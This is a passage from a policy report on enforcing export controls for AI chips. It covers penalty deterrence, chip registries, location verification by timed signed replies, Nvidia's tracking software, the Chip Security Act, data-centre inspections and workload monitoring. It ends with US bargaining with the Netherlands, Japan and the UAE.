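Intelligence agencies can learn who really owns a trading company or where it plans to send its servers. CNAS wants the Director of National Intelligence to make export enforcement a top priority and to set up a joint analysis team with the Commerce Department. But intelligence can be ambiguous, and agencies are often unwilling to show it to a foreign government or a court. In the Megaspeed case, American officials disagreed about whether the evidence showed an executive was working for Chinese intelligence, according to CNN reporting summarised by MeriTalk. China calls the accusation groundless. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

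### When a penalty deters

In the simplest model, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule when:

detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation

If a company expects to gain $10 million from a violation and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to make the violation unprofitable on average, because 0.25 × $40 million = $10 million. At a 10 per cent chance, it has to exceed $100 million. The penalty here includes any money the authorities confiscate.

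The 25 per cent figure is Epoch AI's assumption about how much smuggling is discovered, and the chance of punishment is lower. If half of the discovered cases ended in a penalty, the company in the example would face a 12.5 per cent chance of punishment, and the penalty would have to exceed $80 million.

The maximum civil penalty in the United States is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. If the chance of punishment is 25 per cent, a fine of twice the transaction's value has an expected cost of half that value, so it deters a sale only if the profit is less than half the price. Smugglers can earn more than that. Epoch AI lists an order of about 2,000 chips with an original price of around $50 million and a resale price of $103 million, a gain of about $53 million before other costs.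 The maximum fine on the resale price would be $206 million, with an expected cost of $51.5 million, so it would not quite have deterred the sale.

*AI Technology Export Enforcement* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026) describes two very large recent penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company through a South Korean subsidiary. In July 2025 the design software company Cadence agreed to pay BIS and the Justice Department more than $140 million for violations between 2015 and 2020. If violators had a 25 per cent chance of being punished, these penalties would deter violations that gained them up to $63 million and $35 million respectively.

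Most penalties are far smaller. BIS imposed about $108 million in 53 administrative cases in fiscal year 2025, but $95 million of that came from Cadence. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. If the chance of punishment is 25 per cent, a $250,000 penalty deters only gains of up to about $63,000. Many of these cases were probably minor, so the average is a poor guide to what a large chip smuggler would pay.

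Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called the penalties before the Trump administration "anemic". Total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but Kessler's assistant secretary for enforcement, David Peters, told Congress that companies too often treat penalties as a cost of doing business. Peters wants a higher maximum. Fines also have little effect on a shell company that can dissolve before anyone collects. Prison sentences and bans on receiving American goods may deter the people behind it more. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions of individuals and companies in fiscal year 2025, and the agency issued 29 orders denying export privileges.

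Better detection can substitute for larger fines. If BIS raised the chance of punishment from 25 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed in the first example would fall from $40 million to $20 million. Better detection requires more people, and BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, according to reporting by The Atlantic cited in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $235 million, less than a third of the value of Megaspeed's imports in November 2025. For 2027 it has requested $450 million, including money for 290 more agents and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

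Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). There is some support for this, since in fiscal year 2025 the enforcement branch cost $87 million and brought in $192 million in penalties and $81 million in forfeitures. But this income depends on a few large cases, and an agency that deterred violations well would collect less.

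More funding would not solve all of BIS's problems. The congressional auditor GAO found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without any long-term workforce plan. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees left the Commerce Department over 18 months. The department also assigned three or four BIS agents at a time to Lutnick's personal security, citing threats against him. *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that current and former employees told NPR that Kessler personally screens every licence application, which creates a bottleneck. More investigators would find more cases like Megaspeed, but senior officials would still have to decide whether to restrict a company.

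### The objection to one-way disclosure

Reporting duties and inspections also reveal details of legitimate business. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) makes this objection to a draft BIS rule that Washington withdrew in March 2026. Under the draft, a company buying more than 1,000 GB300 chips would probably have needed prior approval from the US government. The Chinese analysts argue that applicants would have had to disclose their business models, the customers renting their chips and even the architecture of their AI models. They call this a largely "one-way transparency requirement". American officials could also have claimed a right to inspect servers and read operating logs in other countries, which the analysts see as a challenge to the host country's sovereignty. A data centre that refused would lose its chips, even though agreeing might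 damage its customers' trust.

The draft never took effect, but the remote access rule of November 2026 creates a similar dilemma, since suppliers must ask who owns a data centre's customers. The objection is hard to dismiss as Chinese propaganda, because the Commerce Department promotes exports by American technology companies while it polices their foreign competitors. Washington has also given Singapore only part of the information Singapore requested in the Megaspeed case.

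Inspectors could collect less information, because detecting diversion requires a chip's serial number, owner and address, but not the design of a customer's AI model. The notices that CNAS proposes would cover exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Host officials or an independent auditor could also count the chips and report only discrepancies to the US government, which would go further than the joint check in Singapore in 2025. To make the exchange less one-sided, the US government could give host governments its sales records and its reasons for refusing licences.

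These changes would protect commercial secrets fairly well where the concern is smuggling. Protecting secrets is harder where the concern is remote access, because the inspector has to know who the customers are, and data centres have often promised to keep that confidential. The changes would also not satisfy a government that rejects any American role in regulating its data centres, though it might accept the same checks from its own officials under its own law.

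## Verifying where chips are and what they compute

Technical tools could replace some of the visits and questions that host governments resist. The simplest tool, a registry, lists chips by serial number and owner. Location verification adds evidence of roughly where each chip is, inspection confirms that it is there, and workload monitoring tracks what it computes. Each successive method requires more cooperation from the host country.

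### Chip registries

A registry entry would record a chip's serial number, owner and declared site. The maker would create the entry at the first sale, and every later owner would have to update it. Investigators looking into Megaspeed had only two totals that did not match. With a registry, they could have listed the serial numbers of the missing chips and asked the company to show them each one.

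*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so a verifier can count the chips there. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several sites, each of which may look too small to matter.

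A registry relies on honest reporting. An owner who has sold servers to a buyer in China can keep declaring them at a warehouse in Malaysia. A host government that refuses to take part cannot stop an American chipmaker from recording its first sale, but it can keep the verifier from learning about resales. A willing host would also benefit from a registry: if Malaysia and the United States had shared one, Malaysia's trade minister would not have had to ask Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips.

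### How location verification works

Location verification checks a chip's declared location by timing a message exchange. A chip that supports it holds a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way no other device can copy. The verifier's server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The chip cannot prepare its reply in advance because the number is new each time, and another machine closer to the server cannot answer for it without the key.

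No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The reply therefore sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so a signal with a round trip of 10 milliseconds can have come from at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km if the signal used fibre all the way. A verifier who does not know the signal's route should use the larger figure.

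The result places the chip somewhere within a circle around the server. A reply after 10 milliseconds could come from a chip 1,000 km away or from one in the next building on a slow network. Detours, busy routers and the chip's signing time all add delay, which can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A slow network may therefore cause a false alarm about a chip in Malaysia, but it cannot make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

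The server has to be near the declared site for the circle to be useful. Hainan, China's southern island, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal from Singapore takes at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland, though it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or southern Thailand. A server in California could not rule out China, because a round trip to Singapore takes at least 90 milliseconds and a circle that wide includes all of China.

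Chip locations are harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China, and signing the message could take longer than that. More servers help in many places, because the chip must lie within the area that every server's reply time allows. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a system with several reference servers around the world. Near a border, though, an inspector may have to confirm where the chip is.

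The method depends on keeping the key secret. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from the declared site. They expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on remote checks.

A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be smuggled, broken or switched off. If one chip in a thousand failed to reply on a given day, a fleet of a million would produce 1,000 missing replies. An enforcer would have to allow time for repairs and then look for groups of chips that still don't reply.

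Joseph Hoefer, a critic of the Chip Security Act's first draft, objected that operators could route location signals through other networks or disable them. He also warned in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that a tracking system would attract hackers. Rerouting is a serious problem for tools that infer location from an internet address, but a much smaller one for signed, timed replies, because a detour adds delay. Operators can disable the software, but then their chips show up as missing.

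Hoefer's strongest argument is that a chip's location does not show who is using it, so location verification does little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built a form of location checking into Fleet Intelligence, a program that data centre operators install on their servers. The program estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, which cites Reuters. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026. It works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine only on the two newer generations. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the evidence is weaker for much of the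 existing stock.

The program was optional at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators with smuggled chips could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has since required cloud companies there to enrol if they want to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

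The program's coverage is still small. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* gives Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. According to TecnoAndroid, it also has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will establish locations during official audits. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer in the program, so officials may still have to ask the operator for it.

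### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind by law. The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate then added it, along with two other bills on chip exports, to its version of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package, according to Eastland. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year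 for half a century.

The bill's House sponsor set out its terms on 28 June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Eastland's sources say the bills changed little on their way into the package, so the final version is probably similar. If the president signs it in December 2026, the rule will be due in December 2027.

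News reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate, but Commerce could accept any of several methods:

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, where an American-headquartered company keeps secure control of them
- timed replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

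Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept statements from an American cloud company in Malaysia but require timed replies from a local reseller. This flexibility would suit a host government that bans American monitoring software but allows audits. But it would put local companies at a further disadvantage, much like the exemption for American firms that worries Singapore.

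The method determines how much an enforcer has to trust the operator. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, calls timed replies the hardest option to evade. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that they were also the cheapest. If both claims are right, Commerce would have little reason to prefer paper statements, except where a host government objects to the software.

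Huizenga's text would also let Commerce keep a registry of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. Commerce could demand the information for the registry from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Its rule could require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, and any evidence of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. These powers would fill many of the gaps BIS now faces when chips pass through several resellers.

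The law would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not help much with chips bought there and smuggled straight out. It would cover chips already installed abroad only when their owners moved or sold them, and it would not affect chips already smuggled to China.

The bill does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" that would disable diverted chips. An enforcer who found a chip in China would have evidence for a prosecution but no way to turn the chip off. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor, plans a stricter proposal next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm it had a licence before it could connect.

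### The objections of Nvidia and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

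There is other evidence that the technology works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. According to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. After Nvidia's announcement in November, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. A better objection is that they are untested in the conditions an export control would face, where the chip's owner may want them to fail. Alphabet runs its own data centres and wants its system to work.

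Nvidia's other main objection is that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security. This objection is weak against Fleet Intelligence, which is open source, only reads data and cannot disable a chip. It is stronger against Foster's planned licensing system, because hackers who broke into it might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

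Nvidia has also called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates, which include undiscovered smuggling, suggest otherwise, since even their low end is about a fifth of China's compute.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that buyers of AI chips might choose suppliers that do not track them. He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. Huizenga's text allows for this risk by requiring Commerce to assess foreign chips every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies, enough foreign chips were available without them, and its other powers had not solved the problem.

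The Chinese government opposes all three bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that an embassy spokesman called them "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors in the H20. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the regulator also questioned whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this. Still, a government has reason to worry about software that reports to a company in a rival country, even if the software cannot switch anything off. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, chip utilisation and connections between chips. A foreign intelligence agency could learn something from all three.

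### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can start work without new technology. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. The main obstacle is access, since the host government has to let the inspectors in and the operator has to open its server rooms.

An inspector with a registry would not have to check every chip. Suppose the inspector picks serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

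1 − (1 − share missing)^number checked

At Megaspeed, 37 per cent of the recorded imports were unaccounted for. If that share had really been missing, a random check of ten chips would have found at least one gap about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.63^10 ≈ 0.99). If only 1 per cent were missing, an inspector would have to check about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. Even BIS's few officers abroad could realistically check either number of chips in a short visit.

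Inspectors must draw the sample from the registry, because they will never find a missing chip by checking only the ones the operator presents. They must also set a short deadline for producing the chosen chips, or the operator could borrow them from another site. As with the Megaspeed gap, a missing chip is a reason to investigate, not proof of diversion.

Inspections stop if the host refuses entry, but the refusal can still have consequences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, where other states can presume that a country blocking inspectors has broken the rules. An agreement could also make refusal a violation, but that works only for countries that have accepted inspections, because a hold-out that never agreed to them breaks no promise by keeping inspectors out.

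### Monitoring what chips compute

Enforcing a rule against large, untested AI models requires evidence of what the chips are doing. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that the owner's declarations about how computing power is used are true, and confirming that there are no large undeclared uses. The second task includes finding any hidden data centres.

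Baker and colleagues describe six separate sources of evidence, which they call layers. Security features inside the chips could keep records of the chips' work. Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

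A verifier can check a declared use of chips by repeating part of it. If the owner declares that a group of chips trained a certain model, the verifier reruns part of the training on other computers and compares the results. The verifier needs the owner's code and data, so both sides have to trust that the data centre used for the rerun will not leak them. Scher and Thiergart call such a jointly trusted data centre "a tall order".

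The verifier can look for undeclared uses by accounting for chip time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 30 days (720 hours), they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms how the owner used 6.8 million of them, 400,000 remain. A forbidden training run that needs 2 million chip-hours could not have happened there. But ten such data centres would together have 4 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for two forbidden runs if developers can train across sites. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders from every site, and may have to monitor small data centres too.

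Power readings might help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use with less access to code. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government tries to disguise the work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. A data centre could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could then run an existing model but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections, but would not have to see any code. New methods that let distant chips train together with less communication would make the limit less effective.

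Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would both monitor and control AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, without revealing the contents to the verifier. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

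Other versions need more work. Baker and colleagues classed FlexHEGs as network devices and found that the strongest forms require redesigned hardware around the chip. Researchers also have to prove that the devices are secure and work out how to tell from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to tackle every problem they identified, but in 2025 they expected that a determined state could get around the chip-based and external devices until research advanced substantially.

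A tool can be useful for export enforcement without meeting that standard. A trading company that resells servers has far fewer resources than a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory, so location verification could catch many resellers well before it was good enough for an agreement between great powers.

The processors can also restrict chips, and few governments would install them if another country could use that power to cut off their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A holdout country might accept the processors if it had a vote on their use, though it would still have to trust whoever made them.

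### When the host refuses, and chips made elsewhere

A host government can refuse inspectors, block monitoring software or do both. The table lists what each mechanism could still show in those cases. Its judgements on readiness follow Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart, except that they also account for Nvidia's later progress on location checks.

| Mechanism | Readiness | If the host refuses entry | If the host blocks software or firmware updates | Chips made outside the regime |
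|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Possible now, with a duty to report | First sales stay visible, but resales may not | No effect | Absent unless their makers report them |
| Location verification | In use on some Nvidia chips; needs stronger protection against states | Works remotely if the chips can connect and a server is near enough | Works only where operators have already installed it and may keep using it | No evidence without the maker's help |
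| Inspection | Possible now | Stops | No effect | Inspectors can count those at sites they enter |
| Workload checks inside the chip | Some features exist, with serious security problems | Could work remotely | Stops on chips that need the update | No evidence without the maker's help |
| Network devices, FlexHEGs and sensors | Need research and testing | Nobody can install them or check them for tampering | Little effect on separate devices | Could work if the host admits the devices |
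| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possible now, with uncertain results | Interviews mostly stop, but the rest can continue | No effect | Can cover any chip |

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. This is reasonable for states that want an agreement, but access is what a hold-out is most likely to refuse. Location verification is the most useful remote tool against a hold-out, but the hold-out can defeat it by ordering operators to remove the software. The supplier would then know which chips had stopped responding and could refuse to sell more, but it would not know where the missing chips had gone.

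Chips made outside the regime are harder to verify. According to Townhall, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These are counts of chips, not H100-equivalents, so they overstate Huawei's share of computing power where its chips are weaker than Nvidia's. But no American registry lists Huawei's chips, and the company has no reason to give an American verifier the keys needed for a location check.

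The Dutch decision to keep selling DUV machines therefore makes verification harder as well as adding to China's computing power, because more machines allow Chinese fabs to make more chips that no foreign registry covers. Without access to those fabs, outsiders could estimate an upper limit on the number of such chips from the number of machines installed, the wafers each can process and the share of usable chips. The limit would be loose, since not all of the machines make AI chips. To find out where the chips went, a verifier would have to rely on intelligence, informants and satellite images of data centres, unless the Chinese government let inspectors in.

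## Bargaining for alignment

Registries, inspections and location checks all work better when the hold-out's own officials help. Complying countries therefore usually respond to non-compliance first by offering the hold-out incentives to cooperate. These countries, in practice mostly the United States, can make five kinds of offer.

| Offer | Problem it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared intelligence | The hold-out doubts the security case | Does nothing about lost sales |
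| Exemption from American licensing | The hold-out resents foreign control of its exports | Weak incentive if the exemption comes first |
| A narrower list | The controls cost the hold-out's firms too much | May leave out machines that can still make advanced chips |
| Compensation | The hold-out's firms lose sales | Expensive, and other suppliers will want it too |
| Access to chips, or security cooperation | The hold-out wants something else from the supplier | Leverage falls after delivery |

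Washington has tried several of these on the Netherlands since 2018.

### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American parts fell short of the 25 per cent de minimis threshold, so officials turned to persuading the Dutch government. They held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. On 18 July the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring ASML's technology. ASML's licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch government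 did not renew it.

Reuters mentions no payment or concession in return, but by November the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold that could have brought such machines under American law. The Dutch gave up the sale of one $150 million machine, and ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China. DUV machines stayed uncontrolled, and ASML expected its sales in China to grow in 2020.

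### The arrangement of January 2023

The next bargain covered far more trade. Washington imposed its October 2022 controls alone, and CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons: Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could, and the Biden administration wanted to show its allies that American firms would bear the costs first. This was a gamble, because CSIS thought China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

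In December 2022 BIS put China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, on the Entity List. CSIS thinks the listing helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, presumably because it held back a future rival of ASML and Nikon.

The following month both governments gave assurances that their firms would not backfill American equipment and that they would restrict advanced lithography machines. In return, they got secrecy, which they hoped would make Chinese retaliation less likely. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the governments planned no public announcement. "We can't talk about the deal right now," the deputy commerce secretary told reporters, according to Alper and Shepardson (2023). In March the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament about the new controls without mentioning China, Japan or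 the United States.

CSIS had inferred that the deal would cover all immersion machines, but the Dutch order covered only the NXT:2000i and newer models, and did not cover servicing. The law firm Bird & Bird dates the order to 30 June, with effect from 1 September.

### Licensing returns to The Hague

In October 2023 the United States closed part of the gap by requiring American licences for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled to keep up with two licensing systems, as Sterling reports in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. But the American rule stopped applying once the exporting country controlled the same machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own list, using American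 wording, and ASML began applying for Dutch licences instead of American ones.

The Dutch regained authority over their own exports, and Washington got a Dutch control list that matched its own. The move may not have reduced the number of machines China received. ASML (2024) called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances, and Dutch officials could approve a sale that Washington would have refused.

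In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms had bought before the controls (Fortune, 2024). Two years later ASML could still service these machines.

### Exemptions for countries with equivalent controls

The same offer is now part of American regulations. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception for countries that adopt controls comparable to its new ones on semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing technology, according to the National Law Review. The exception covers only the items and countries listed in a table. Within two weeks BIS had added Denmark, Finland and Japan, according to its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

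A later exemption is much more generous. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it largely exempted exports from 33 countries, provided the exporter has no Chinese parent. The list, in BIS's *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), includes the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Unlisted countries can earn an exemption from the part of the rule that covers the most advanced equipment by adopting equivalent controls. Listed countries don't have to adopt them, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that these countries belong to the multilateral regimes and have the authority to control the equipment.

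The Netherlands is exempt because it could match the American controls, whether or not it does. South Korea could gain an exemption by aligning, but the Netherlands already has one and can only lose it. The September exception is better designed, because a country gets the reward only for controls it has adopted.

The Dutch kept following American changes anyway. Six weeks after the December rule, the trade minister announced that some measuring and inspection equipment would need an export licence from April 2025. The requirement covers optical and electron-beam systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, according to *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (van Gerven, 2025). *Klever* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) said the change affected "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". The same month, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said the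 two countries "are aligned" on China but expected President Trump to press as hard as President Biden had, according to *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (Bloomberg, 2025).

Servicing continued, as did many sales of older machines. ASML expected China's share of its revenue to fall to 20 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*, but the actual share was 29 per cent.

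| American step or request | Dutch measure in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 | September 2023 | 11 months |
| Licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, October 2023 | September 2024 | 11 months, with American licensing in the meantime |
| Equipment rule of December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |
| Request to end servicing, by April 2024 | None by December 2026 | 32 months so far |

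The Dutch moved fastest on a measure that affected few products. They have not moved on servicing, which Washington may need most.

### Japan and the United Arab Emirates

Japan acted sooner than the Netherlands and controlled more equipment. Its controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, nine months after the American ones. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that they covered etching, deposition and cleaning machines as well as lithography, and applied to every destination so as not to single out China. China's foreign minister still objected, telling his Japanese counterpart that Japan should not "help a villain do evil".

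Japan's government also promised more money for Rapidus, which plans to make advanced chips in Japan. Rapidus will need machines, so the subsidy may give Japanese toolmakers some domestic orders to replace lost Chinese ones. But Japan's longer control list has not necessarily reduced sales, because its licensing has no presumption of denial and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced Chinese fabs.

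Washington can offer chip-buying countries access to advanced chips in return for security commitments. The United Arab Emirates wanted Nvidia's best chips for large data centres, but American officials worried that China would get the chips or be able to use them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

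This kind of bargain is easier to enforce than the Dutch one, because the supplier can deliver in batches and stop if the buyer breaks the terms, whereas the Netherlands received its exemption all at once. Even so, the supplier has little leverage over chips it has already delivered, since they can keep working for years. The supplier must also be willing to stop deliveries, and a government that promotes chip exports has reasons to continue them.

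### Compensation and narrower lists

Park argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allies. For example, IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief warned that a full servicing ban in China could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Servicing there brings in only about 4 per cent of ASML's sales, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales too. Based on ASML's expected revenue for 2026, the loss would be €6 billion to €7 billion a year, roughly 30 times BIS's budget.

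Covering ASML's lost profit instead of its lost revenue would cost less, especially in 2027 and 2028, when it may be able to sell some of the machines elsewhere. Orders for machines could also replace cash compensation. CSIS suggested in 2023 that new subsidised factories in the United States, Europe and Asia might buy the machines that China no longer could. But any payment would set a precedent. Tokyo Electron would want the same, and American toolmakers would object if Washington paid only their foreign rivals.

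A narrower list reduces the cost directly. amuse on X, a conservative newsletter that opposes the MATCH Act, describes a possible deal in which the Dutch would stop servicing the most capable machines at several advanced Chinese plants, share intelligence on users and let Washington verify compliance. In return, they would keep case-by-case licensing for a defined set of older factories. American rules already make a similar distinction. In 2023 they allowed SMIC to buy general-purpose equipment for its 28-nanometre plants that it could not buy for its 14-nanometre plants.

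However, both kinds of plant can use the same machine. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would reach 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometres with DUV machines, though with worse yields at each step. Someone would have to check that each machine stayed in the factory named on its licence, and BIS has little ability to investigate inside China. ASML's engineers visit the machines, so requiring ASML to report relocations may be the most practical safeguard.

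### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a broader framework for coordinating AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that the number of signatories grew from the original seven to 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands and the Emirates are members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

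Some observers have called Pax Silica a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counters that the State Department has always presented it as being about AI more than semiconductors. Its declaration is non-binding, according to the *Pax Silica* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, so members have no enforceable duty to control exports. Singapore was an original signatory and still says it has no legal duty to enforce American controls. The Netherlands was a member by June 2026 and rejected the MATCH Act in November.

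The benefits are also modest. Signatories get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that sell them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The Netherlands matters to the controls because of what it sells, so help with buying is a weak incentive.

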